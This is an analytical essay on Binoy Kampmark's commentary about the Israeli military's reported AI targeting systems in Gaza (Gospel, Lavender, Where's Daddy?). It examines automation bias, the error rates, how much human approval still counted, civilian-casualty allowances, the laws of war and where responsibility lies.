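# Binoy Kampmark on AI-Assisted Targeting in Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

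## What Kampmark wrote and the reports he was answering

Binoy Kampmark is a columnist who lectures at RMIT University in Melbourne. In April 2024 he wrote *Death By Algorithm*, on the New Zealand news site Scoop, in response to reports that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military, had used artificial intelligence to choose people and buildings to bomb in the Gaza Strip. He has no inside knowledge of the systems, and nearly every fact about them in the column comes from an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Israeli sister publications in English and Hebrew respectively. Searches found no other column by him on the subject from November 2023 to December 2024. He returned to military AI on 8 September 2026 with *Autonomous weapons and killer robots*, in the Australian journal On Line Opinion.

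The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel's air campaign soon ran short of targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retold an exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi replied that there were not that many approved targets. Intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that in earlier wars, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had used up its targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Yet by 10 November 2023 the IDF had, by its own count, attacked 15,000 targets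 in 35 days.

Abraham's article of 30 November 2023 was the first of two investigations into where so many targets came from. The second, published in April 2024, prompted Kampmark's column.

### The Gospel: buildings

In the November article, Abraham gave three likely causes of the destruction. These were wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian deaths, and an AI system that the IDF calls the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). The system was already publicly known, as the IDF spokesperson had announced on 2 November that the IDF used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Abraham added accounts of the system's use from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community.

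The Gospel grew out of a targets directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts, which the IDF set up in 2019 to build a bank of targets before any war started. Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the London defence institute RUSI, listed the directorate's raw material in *Israel's Targeting AI*: drone footage, intercepted communications, other surveillance data, open-source information, and records of how individuals and large groups move and behave. The Gospel reportedly processes this material and recommends sites to bomb, including the private homes of people the IDF suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The resulting target file also gives the number of civilians a strike would probably kill.

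An analyst then confirms the target and a commander approves or rejects it. According to Sylvia, the IDF describes its goal as a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and that of a human analyst. A former intelligence officer, however, told +972 Magazine that a person looks over each target before the attack but need not spend long on it. A member of the directorate told the magazine that staff worked to a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

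The best-known figure for the system's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the directorate's "machine" had generated 100 new targets a day, whereas "there were times" when the IDF produced 50 a year. He was describing the May 2021 operation, more than two years before the war, and the 50 a year refers to lean periods rather than an average. For autumn 2023, only the rate of attack is available. The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with roughly 136 a day in 2021. It is unknown how many of the 15,000 came from the Gospel. Of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, the IDF classed 1,329 as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Abraham's sources described this category as a way to put civilian pressure on Hamas. The category dates from 2014, well before the Gospel.

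### Lavender: people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the second investigation, came out on 3 April and disclosed a system that marks people. Abraham traced the need for it to a change of policy. In earlier wars, the IDF limited "human targets", people it could kill at home even with civilians around, to senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of each man's rank, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home, which was feasible for a few dozen names. After 7 October the IDF made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of men. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones, and a senior officer, B., said, "We didn't know who the junior operatives were."

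Lavender reportedly used a common machine-learning method. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics, or "features", such people tend to share. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The sources did not list the features, but Abraham took examples from a 2021 book on building a "target machine", which does not mention Lavender by name. His examples were sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He identified the book's pseudonymous author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

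Lavender's ratings depend heavily on the examples used to train it. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not regard the ministry's employees as militants. If the software has learned that a civil defence worker's pattern of calls is typical of a militant, it will also give high ratings to other civilians with similar patterns.

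Someone has to set the rating above which a person becomes a target. An officer identified as "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science centre, described this step for a similar system in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." B. said that during the war officers moved the threshold according to the demand for targets. On days without enough targets, superiors shouted for more and officers attacked at a lower rating, at which the software flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

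Four of the sources said Lavender had marked 37,000 Palestinians, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. B. called this the system's peak and said the total "changed all the time". The figure is higher than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members whom Israel estimated to be in Gaza, according to the November investigation, though Lavender's list also covered Islamic Jihad. It is the number of people marked, not the number attacked or killed, and the IDF denies that any such kill list exists. Officers checked the marked names before a strike, spending about 20 seconds on each, according to B.

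### Where's Daddy?: location

To bomb someone on a list, the military also had to know where he was. The IDF's surveillance could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house, and sources told +972 Magazine that this made the home the easiest place to find a marked man. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", did the tracking. Officers entered names, and the software followed thousands of people at once. When one of them came home, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. Three sources said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior men, to save the more expensive ones.

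In the first two weeks, officers reportedly entered several thousand names, including all members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said they later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Fairly junior officers could add names. One recalled adding about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

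The Gospel and Lavender overlap more than Abraham suggested in his April investigation, where he wrote that the first marks buildings and the second marks people. His November sources had already described the Gospel as recommending the homes of suspected militants, including junior ones. A family house could therefore become a target because the Gospel had recommended it, or because Lavender had marked a resident and a tracking program had placed him inside. Neither article explains how the IDF divided the work between the two systems.

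### Decision support and autonomous weapons

On these accounts, each of the three systems passes a recommendation, a rating or an alert to a person, who formally makes the decision. Software of this kind is called a decision-support system, as distinct from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer built around a fictional war, gives a simple example in which algorithms scan satellite images of a town for unusual activity and in a month flag twelve sites as potential targets, which soldiers then look into. Legal and policy writers have mostly classed the Gaza systems as decision support too. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), from the US military academy at West Point, discusses AI in the war as a "decision support tool in targeting", and IEMed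 (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, describes the Gospel and Lavender as tools that help combine intelligence into target profiles.

B.'s description of the early weeks comes close to the border between the two. He said officers "put everything into automated systems" and that a marked man became a target as soon as he was at home. But people had still entered the man's name and had to authorise the bomb.

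### The sources, and what outsiders could check

The Lavender investigation rests on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The book and the lecture add some support from outside that group, showing that senior figures in Unit 8200 wanted a machine for finding human targets and had used one by 2021, when, "Col. Yoav" said, it helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Only the six officers' testimony covers how Lavender was used after 7 October. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) carried the same revelations, but it drew on the same accounts, which +972 had shared with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted.

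The witnesses also differ on timing, which affects how many deaths one can trace to Lavender. Sources said the sweeping approval of its lists came about two weeks into the war, and one said that everyone on those lists was added to the tracking programs a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Another source, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. If E. is right, the bombing of junior men's homes was largely over before Lavender's lists came into full use. Five months later, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) still used the word "reportedly" when describing the systems.

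Sylvia at first thought it unlikely that the IDF was using such a sophisticated and autonomous system. In his first commentary for RUSI, written when only the Gospel was known, he argued that to create a target, software would have to accept many formats of data, weigh the reliability of each item, combine the result with existing records and, allegedly, estimate civilian deaths, which would put it far ahead of anything other militaries had in the field. He also doubted that commanders would trust a system that gave no reasons for its choices. They would probably want several people to cross-check each strike, which would use up at least some of the time saved. He thought it much more likely that software picked out patterns and areas of interest while people created the targets.

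Nearly nine months into the war, he revised this in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. He wrote that the reporting on Lavender had "challenged many assumptions", and that the large number of targets struck supported the view that people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each one. He did not declare the published accounts true, writing that nobody outside can fully judge them without full access to the IDF's systems. But he added that even the tool the IDF describes, which only brings intelligence together, would reasonably count as decision support.

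His inference from the numbers is only suggestive. Several hundred people could in principle prepare 430 targets a day, each preparing one or two, and part of the list already existed when the war began. But Kochavi, who had commanded the IDF, made a remark about 50 targets a year, which is evidence against the idea that they did it all by hand.

### The argument of the April 2024 column

Kampmark begins with the old fear that machines will start to kill on their own, and replies that human operators are already using AI-driven systems in war. He disputes the promise that good enough software will make warfare precise, so that fewer civilians and more combatants die. He calls this a "teasing illusion" and says Gaza has dispelled it. He quotes Brianna Rosen of the law and security journal Just Security, who wrote that AI had helped Israel expand its sets of targets instead of limiting harm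 to civilians.

He then retells the Lavender investigation. He cites the complaint in the Unit 8200 commander's book about a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and he reads it as a plan to do away with human checking and consent. He presents Lavender as a step beyond the Gospel and gives the figure of 37,000. He also describes the wider definition of a human target, the brief reviews, the tracking of men to their homes, and the numbers of civilians commanders were reportedly prepared to kill. He quotes the IDF's denial from the Times of Israel and calls it the IDF's "default position" when such revelations appear.

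Kampmark ends the column by considering who is to blame. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas. Kampmark prefers to speak of "willing, and reckless misidentification" by military personnel who consciously accepted enormous civilian casualties, and he calls the result "a technologically advanced form of mass murder".

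## Did officers still decide? Human approval and automation bias

In his April 2024 column for Scoop, Kampmark writes that the use of Lavender "effectively subsumed the human element" while giving its results "a fictional human credibility". He means that an officer's approval made a machine's choice look like a person's. The idea comes from the Lavender investigation, whose sources told +972 Magazine that they treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision". The officers were describing how much weight they gave the output, while Kampmark is criticizing how their approval made it appear.

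Kampmark never uses the term "automation bias" in the column, but several passages fit it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe it as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. By that standard, quick acceptance is not always biased, because checking every answer wastes time if a machine is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm. Whether Lavender's users were biased therefore depends on how often it was wrong and how much harm its mistakes did.

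Kampmark writes that officers were allowed to accept kill lists "without demur or scrutiny", giving as little as 20 seconds to each target, even though about 10 percent of the markings were known to be wrong. In his September 2026 column, he came closer to describing automation bias, writing that human control was thinning in favour of "the uncritical human consumer of data".

### The "human bottleneck"

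Kampmark first cites as evidence *The Human-Machine Team*, a book the commander of Unit 8200 published in 2021 as "Brigadier General Y.S." The general complained that, however many people work on targets in a war, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". Kampmark concludes from his remarks on the "human bottleneck" that a machine that generates targets "dispenses with the need to seek human approval" for a killing.

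The general did name approval among the things that slow an army down, so Kampmark's reading has some basis. But according to +972 Magazine, he also wrote that the decision whether to attack would remain a human one, even with tens of thousands of targets. "Col. Yoav" likewise said in his Tel Aviv lecture that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Kampmark mentions neither statement. A few paragraphs later, he also undercuts his own reading by describing officers accepting the lists and authorising the bombing. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that approval remained a step in the procedure but came to involve little scrutiny.

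The general still faced a real problem. If each name took an hour to review, a hundred analysts working eight-hour days would need about 46 days to review 37,000 names. An army that wanted a list that long within weeks needed far more analysts or much shorter reviews.

### Twenty seconds

B., who gave the figure of 20 seconds per target, was describing his own normal practice and did "dozens of them every day". Kampmark's "as little as 20 seconds" is a fair paraphrase, but he omits what the time was for. Sources told +972 Magazine that for junior men the only check on the machine's choice was whether the target was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. said it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one.

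This detail would have helped Kampmark's argument more than the number of seconds. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, a small part of a shift, so lack of time alone can hardly explain such short checks. Checking only a person's sex does not need to take longer. But B. said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", a separate step that his 20 seconds do not include. A reader of the column could easily think the whole approval took 20 seconds.

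Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) question the figure in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how military cadets use AI advice. They write that the reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cite a Washington Post report of December 2024 but don't discuss the matter further. B.'s first-hand account is more specific, but it comes from one officer. The two accounts may both be true, since commanders who accept 90 percent confidence have little reason to ask for a long review.

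### The 10 percent error rate

According to +972 Magazine, the error rate came from a check that intelligence staff did by hand about two weeks into the war, on a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. Kampmark accurately says that officers had permission despite the known errors, but he does not mention the sample, whose result led the army to give that permission.

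The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 400 names, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 13 percent because of sampling error alone. Lowering the threshold on days when there were too few targets probably raised the share of mistakes, and the magazine mentions no second test at a lower threshold.

It is unclear what counted as a mistake. One passage describes checking whether targets were affiliated with Hamas, while in another the 10 percent counted as errors are people outside its military wing. A policeman employed by the Hamas government could be a correct result under the first definition and an error under the second. One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch concluded more generally that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in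 Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Taken at face value, a 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names means 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants. At 20 seconds a name, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could complete in three working days.

Neither number is a count of deaths, since the IDF did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Some strikes hit a house when the intended target was elsewhere. The 3,700 also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on men Lavender had identified correctly. The total of 206 hours is correct only if somebody reviewed every name once, at B.'s pace.

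Checking a target's sex could catch few of Lavender's errors. Sources said the people it wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, residents who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. According to B., most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", all of whom would pass the check. If a quarter of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, a generous assumption, the check would remove 925 names and leave 2,775 men, lowering the error rate from 10 percent to a little under 8. The sources said a civilian man marked by mistake had no other safeguard.

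### The IDF's reply

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It denied using any AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict who was one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Kampmark quotes the denial and the description of a database, but not the part about independent examination, which answers his charge most directly.

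The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the lecture by "Col. Yoav", who described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The statement describes the review that the rules require, but not how long analysts took or how many names they rejected. If they rejected roughly one name in ten, they were probably catching the errors that the test had found, whereas a rate near zero would support B.'s description of himself as "a stamp of approval".

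In *Expedient or Reckless?* (April 2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two accounts. He pointed out that both sides agree on much of what the software does. It gathers data about people according to criteria that humans have set and displays those who fit. Used as a first step, with enough analysts to examine each result, it would work like a specialised search engine. He suggested that the IDF was describing the tools as designed and the procedure as written, while the intelligence officers were describing what happened under the pressure of the first weeks, when a tool for collecting information became a tool for validating targets. He also noted that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

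This is plausible, and it doesn't require either side to have invented its account. Elliott's supporting evidence is weaker. He calculated from IDF announcements that aircraft hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That leaves about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which he thought too little for diligent review. But those 100 hours came well before the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists, so the figure is evidence of general haste, and some of the targets were probably already on file.

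Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment below the article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, and that in large-scale combat they often cannot have one do so. He also criticised Elliott for trusting unnamed sources. Elliott replied that haste was harder to excuse in the first week, when Israel had no troops in Gaza to protect. A review in which someone looks at the evidence can change the outcome. Cox, who had taken part in thousands of target reviews, wrote that on several occasions his concerns had averted a strike that would undoubtedly have killed civilians.

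Some defenders of the process also say such reviews took place in Gaza. Elliott cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the software's part "very preliminary" and describe a target room in which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations and send some back. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden University, describes a similar chain in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), in which analysts review the names and a commander gives final approval. She warns that the reports are difficult to verify, but still concludes that militaries must leave enough time to check what the software recommends. Several reviewers protect a wrongly marked man only if at least one of them looks at the intelligence behind the name.

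### Bias, orders and accepted errors

An officer who approves a wrong name in 20 seconds may trust the machine too much. He may also be obeying an order to approve names quickly, or he may know about the errors and accept them. Only the first is automation bias. Better training might reduce it, but would do little for an officer whose superiors have told him not to check.

Some of the testimony does point to automation bias. B. said that officers made fuller checks at first and dropped them once the system seemed to be "getting it right". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Lubin, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News in *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that automation bias had helped to loosen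 target selection. He added that there were too many targets to verify properly in any case.

More of the evidence points to orders and to knowing acceptance of mistakes. Sources told +972 Magazine that once the army had approved the lists, it in effect asked officers to treat a marking as an order and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically" and that the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about the individual case. Another defended this, saying that a junior militant did not justify an intelligence officer's time, so the army had to accept the software's margin of error, including attacks on the wrong people. He knew the software made mistakes and thought them acceptable, so he was not overestimating it.

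B.'s trust in Lavender was partly reasoned. He said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". People under stress do make terrible errors on their own. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected its output. But B.'s comparison leaves out a calmer colleague with time to read the file.

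In his 2026 column Kampmark accused the IDF of "laziness, in deferring to the merits of a killing system". The word fits the testimony poorly because it suggests that officers neglected a check they were supposed to make. His 2024 statement that they had "expansive latitude" to accept the lists is closer, but it still implies that officers were free to choose, when they were following an instruction. Kahn and colleagues are more careful. They write that if standing procedures direct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the organisation's senior levels and not with a bias in the operator.

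### Experiments on AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how strongly people defer to a machine when nobody orders them to, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy military aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

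Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from AI was 19 percent among the people least familiar with AI and peaked at 29 percent among those who knew a little about it. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure reliance in general and not automation bias alone.

The cadet study came closer to the military case. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the question. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent, but those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When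 only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted estimates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians. Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice, which they did in around 45 percent of the trials.

Research on civilian tasks has had similar results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was weaker where experts did work resembling their real jobs. All this weighs against the idea that trained people simply do what a computer tells them.

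The cadet study is weaker evidence about Lavender. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and nobody died when they were wrong. More importantly, they judged the aircraft themselves before seeing any advice, and they could identify it from the picture. They had at most 10 seconds, compared with B.'s 20, and still resisted most of the bad advice. B. started from the machine's answer, was not required to examine the intelligence behind it, and could not tell from a man's voice whether he belonged to Hamas. The reported procedure did not give B. the independent evidence that let the cadets catch mistakes.

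### Approval and moral restraint

Neil Renic, who studies military technology, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argue in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* that even a genuine human decision may be a poor safeguard. Responding to the November 2023 report on the Gospel, they accept that the system was not a fully autonomous weapon, because people still decided whether to strike, but they think it is a mistake to take comfort from this. The people deciding are unlikely to know what data the system has, what it was trained on or how its success was measured. Under time pressure, they also tend to prefer acting to waiting.

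They are more concerned with what the work does to the people who approve the strikes. They draw on Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described how people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. Under what Kelman called authorisation, a person defers to authority and takes part "without really making a decision". Routine then breaks the work into small tasks, which leaves fewer moments for anyone to ask a moral question. Dehumanisation places the victims outside ordinary moral rules. After the Lavender report, Schwarz went further in *Gaza war*, writing that autonomous warfare "is no longer a future scenario". That overstates the case if officers still had to authorise each bombing, but it shows how little she thought their approval mattered.

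Renic and Schwarz offer a theory without measurements, and Kelman's processes have also operated in massacres that involved no computers. Parts of the later testimony fit the theory closely. Officers described having to treat the output as an order and having their task reduced to listening for a man's voice. B., who had lost people on 7 October, told +972 Magazine that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". He meant this as a reason to trust the machine over a grieving soldier. Renic and Schwarz would consider that ease a loss, because reluctance might make an officer stop and check.

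## Who is responsible for the civilian deaths

Kampmark ends his April 2024 column for Scoop by blaming people for the civilian deaths. He finds António Guterres's concern about AI targeting too mild, and uses the terms "willing, and reckless misidentification" and "mass murder" instead.

Guterres's remarks were stronger than the one sentence Kampmark quotes. In the *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza*, he went on to say that no part of a life-and-death decision should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms", and he warned of "blurring accountability". Speaking of seven aid workers killed that week, he said the essential problem was the military strategy and procedures that let such mistakes multiply, rather than who made them. He wanted Israel to change this system, while Kampmark accuses the people who ran it of a guilty state of mind.

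### The responsibility gap

Suppose software marks the wrong man as a target and a bomb kills him. The programmers never chose him, the officer who approved the strike could not see the mistake, and the commander never heard his name. If people deserve blame only for what they controlled and could have known, each of them has an excuse. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap and have discussed it mostly in connection with autonomous weapons, but the worry also applies to decision-support software. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) write in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that military AI tools remain under human oversight but that concerns about accountability for their errors persist.

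Kampmark does not discuss the gap, but his conclusion implies there was none in Gaza. Several experts took a similar view in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher, called the technology problematic but said the army's uses of it were "human decisions". The technology reporter Brian Merchant said AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already had in mind.

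In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) is more pessimistic about whether anyone will answer for the deaths. He calls the human in the loop "a convenient fallacy". When critics say machines are doing the killing, armies point to the officer who approves each strike, although the officer's role has become routine. The software also turns people into data, which helps to exonerate everyone involved in killing them.

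His argument raises a problem for Kampmark, who also writes that Lavender "subsumed the human element". If the officer at the screen contributed almost nothing, it is hard to call him a murderer. Downey's emphasis on "threshold values" suggests that much of the blame belongs to the people who set Lavender's threshold and to whoever wrote the rules for using it.

### The choices commanders made

Commanders, not software, set the policies Kampmark describes: treating men of all ranks as targets, bombing them at home, and deciding in advance how many civilians could be killed along with each target.

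Targeting all ranks was not unlawful in itself. In the Lavender investigation, which Green Social Thought republished, an intelligence officer identified as A. was highly critical of the bombing but said that killing any Hamas soldier was "clearly permitted". The IDF also says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. But sources in the investigation said that the earlier limit on home strikes had kept them proportionate. After 7 October the army was bombing family houses to kill men one officer called "garbage targets".

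A. said the IDF bombed men at home "as a first option", and gave the example of one Hamas member in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children, who would make up most of the dead. According to UN figures the magazine cited, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families.

Kampmark accurately reports that a strike on a junior operative was allowed to kill "up to 15 or 20 civilians" in the first weeks. One source gave the limit as 20 and another as 15. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because a whole family at home exceeded it. Commanders then raised the limit again.

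Kampmark mistakenly writes that the army authorised the deaths of "up to 100 civilians" to kill senior figures, which weakens his own case. The magazine reported that the army authorised *more than* 100 civilian deaths on several occasions to kill a single battalion or brigade commander. A source put the number at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023.

### What an allowance permits

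An allowance is the maximum number of civilians that officers may expect a strike to kill, not the number who die. Suppose the allowance is 15, and officers expect strikes on three houses to kill 4, 12 and 18 civilians. They may bomb the first two houses, but must drop the third strike or refer it to a higher commander. If their estimates are right, the two strikes kill 16 civilians, whereas multiplying the allowance by two would give 30. Multiplying it by all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked would give 555,000 deaths, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population. In the Nofal strike, for which the army had reportedly authorised about 300 deaths, a resident recalled around 50 bodies on the first day of a five-day search.

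The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a defence of the IDF based partly on IDF briefings, explains that such thresholds determine how senior a commander must be to approve a strike. That commander must still judge whether the expected deaths are excessive, so being above or below the threshold doesn't settle whether a strike is lawful.

A. said the procedure did not work as it should for junior targets, because officers could kill anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, along with up to 20 civilians, without special permission. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," he said. By his account, officers only had to keep civilian deaths within that limit.

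The ceiling on civilian deaths also applied to an estimate that could be badly wrong. Sources said software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house of ten counted as five. An officer allowed five civilian deaths could then approve a strike that would kill ten if everyone had stayed. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

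The sources said the army stopped watching houses to check these estimates, to save time. It also stopped checking how many people had died in strikes on junior men, or even whether the intended target was among them. Without those checks, it had little chance of learning that its estimates were too low.

### The laws of war and Israel's case

Two rules of war are relevant to Kampmark's charge. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a strike on a policeman whom Lavender has wrongly marked as a fighter raises a question under this rule. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. This question arises when the target is a real fighter asleep beside his children.

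The law sets no number of deaths that counts as excessive. In The National's *Data-driven deaths*, the lawyer Olivia Flasch gave the example of a commander who is 80 percent sure that he has found the mastermind of an armed group, whose death would probably end the war. Killing the mastermind would bring a high military advantage, she said, but the newspaper added that the same assessment did not apply to rank-and-file fighters.

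Israel says it followed these rules. The IDF told the Guardian that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. It added that commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, "and naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight". This is a fair description of the rule, so a high death toll alone cannot prove a strike unlawful. The IDF also "outright rejects" any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

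Israel also argues that Hamas places fighters and weapons among civilians and uses them as human shields. The six intelligence officers partly agreed, saying that Hamas deliberately runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and that militants travel in ambulances. This helps explain civilian deaths in attacks on tunnels and command posts. It is a weaker defence of the home strikes, because the officers said the army routinely chose to bomb men in houses where no military activity was taking place.

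The scale of the war is a better argument for Israel. The Cipher Brief puts Hamas's strength at 35,000 to 40,000 fighters in 24 battalions and says that no earlier campaign against Hamas was comparable. An army trying to destroy such a force has reason to kill ordinary soldiers, and it cannot send every decision to a general. But proportionality applies to each attack, so the aim of destroying Hamas does not make every junior member worth 15 or 20 civilian lives, particularly when the officers involved thought some of these men hardly mattered.

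### "Misidentification" and "mass murder"

Kampmark's two phrases describe different wrongs. A person who makes an honest error reasonably believes something false. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A person intends a death if he aims to cause it. International criminal law generally also treats him as intending it if he knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

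If the testimony is true, "reckless misidentification" fairly describes the wrong markings. The officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so they knew the risk in each approval. For the commanders who authorised use of the whole list, mistakes were almost certain. If errors occur independently, the chance that a list of 100 names contains no errors is about 1 in 38,000.

Officers expected the wives, children and neighbours to be there, and the allowance for civilian deaths existed to cover them. The word "misidentification" therefore leaves out most of the civilians whose deaths Kampmark describes, because nobody had misidentified them.

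"Mass murder" does include them, but foreseeing civilian deaths is not enough to prove it, since the laws of war permit some deaths that an attacker foresees. A legal charge would require proof that officers aimed at civilians or knowingly launched attacks that would kill too many of them. Kampmark does not examine individual strikes for such proof. His phrase is more convincing as a moral judgment on commanders who, by these accounts, accepted many deaths for little military gain. D., another of the officers, said the policy was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", though he added that nobody had told them revenge was the goal.

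An officer who trusted the software's figure of five occupants, and had no means of checking it, has a partial excuse, but the people who told him to use figures they knew were unreliable have no such excuse. Officers still bear some of the blame themselves. The officer who had added some 1,200 names to a tracking system on his own initiative told the magazine, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

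The IDF told The National in 2025 that no tool it uses "creates a target" and that a human in the chain has to do so. If that is true, humans are answerable for every target. In the same reply, the IDF said Lavender recommends whom an intelligence officer should look into, which is a larger role than it acknowledged in 2024, when it called the system "simply a database".

### Evidence since April 2024

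In December 2024, The New York Times published an investigation of Israel's strike rules based on interviews with more than 100 people. It found that mid-ranking officers had received authority to strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk, according to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the same investigation, said that officers in earlier conflicts could risk up to five civilian lives and, on rare occasions, ten. A senior officer said the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

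The IDF acknowledged the change but said it had kept to the law, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. It later tightened some of the rules, though its tolerance for civilian casualties stayed above the pre-war level. This strongly supports Kampmark's claims about the allowances, which no longer depend on a handful of unnamed officers.

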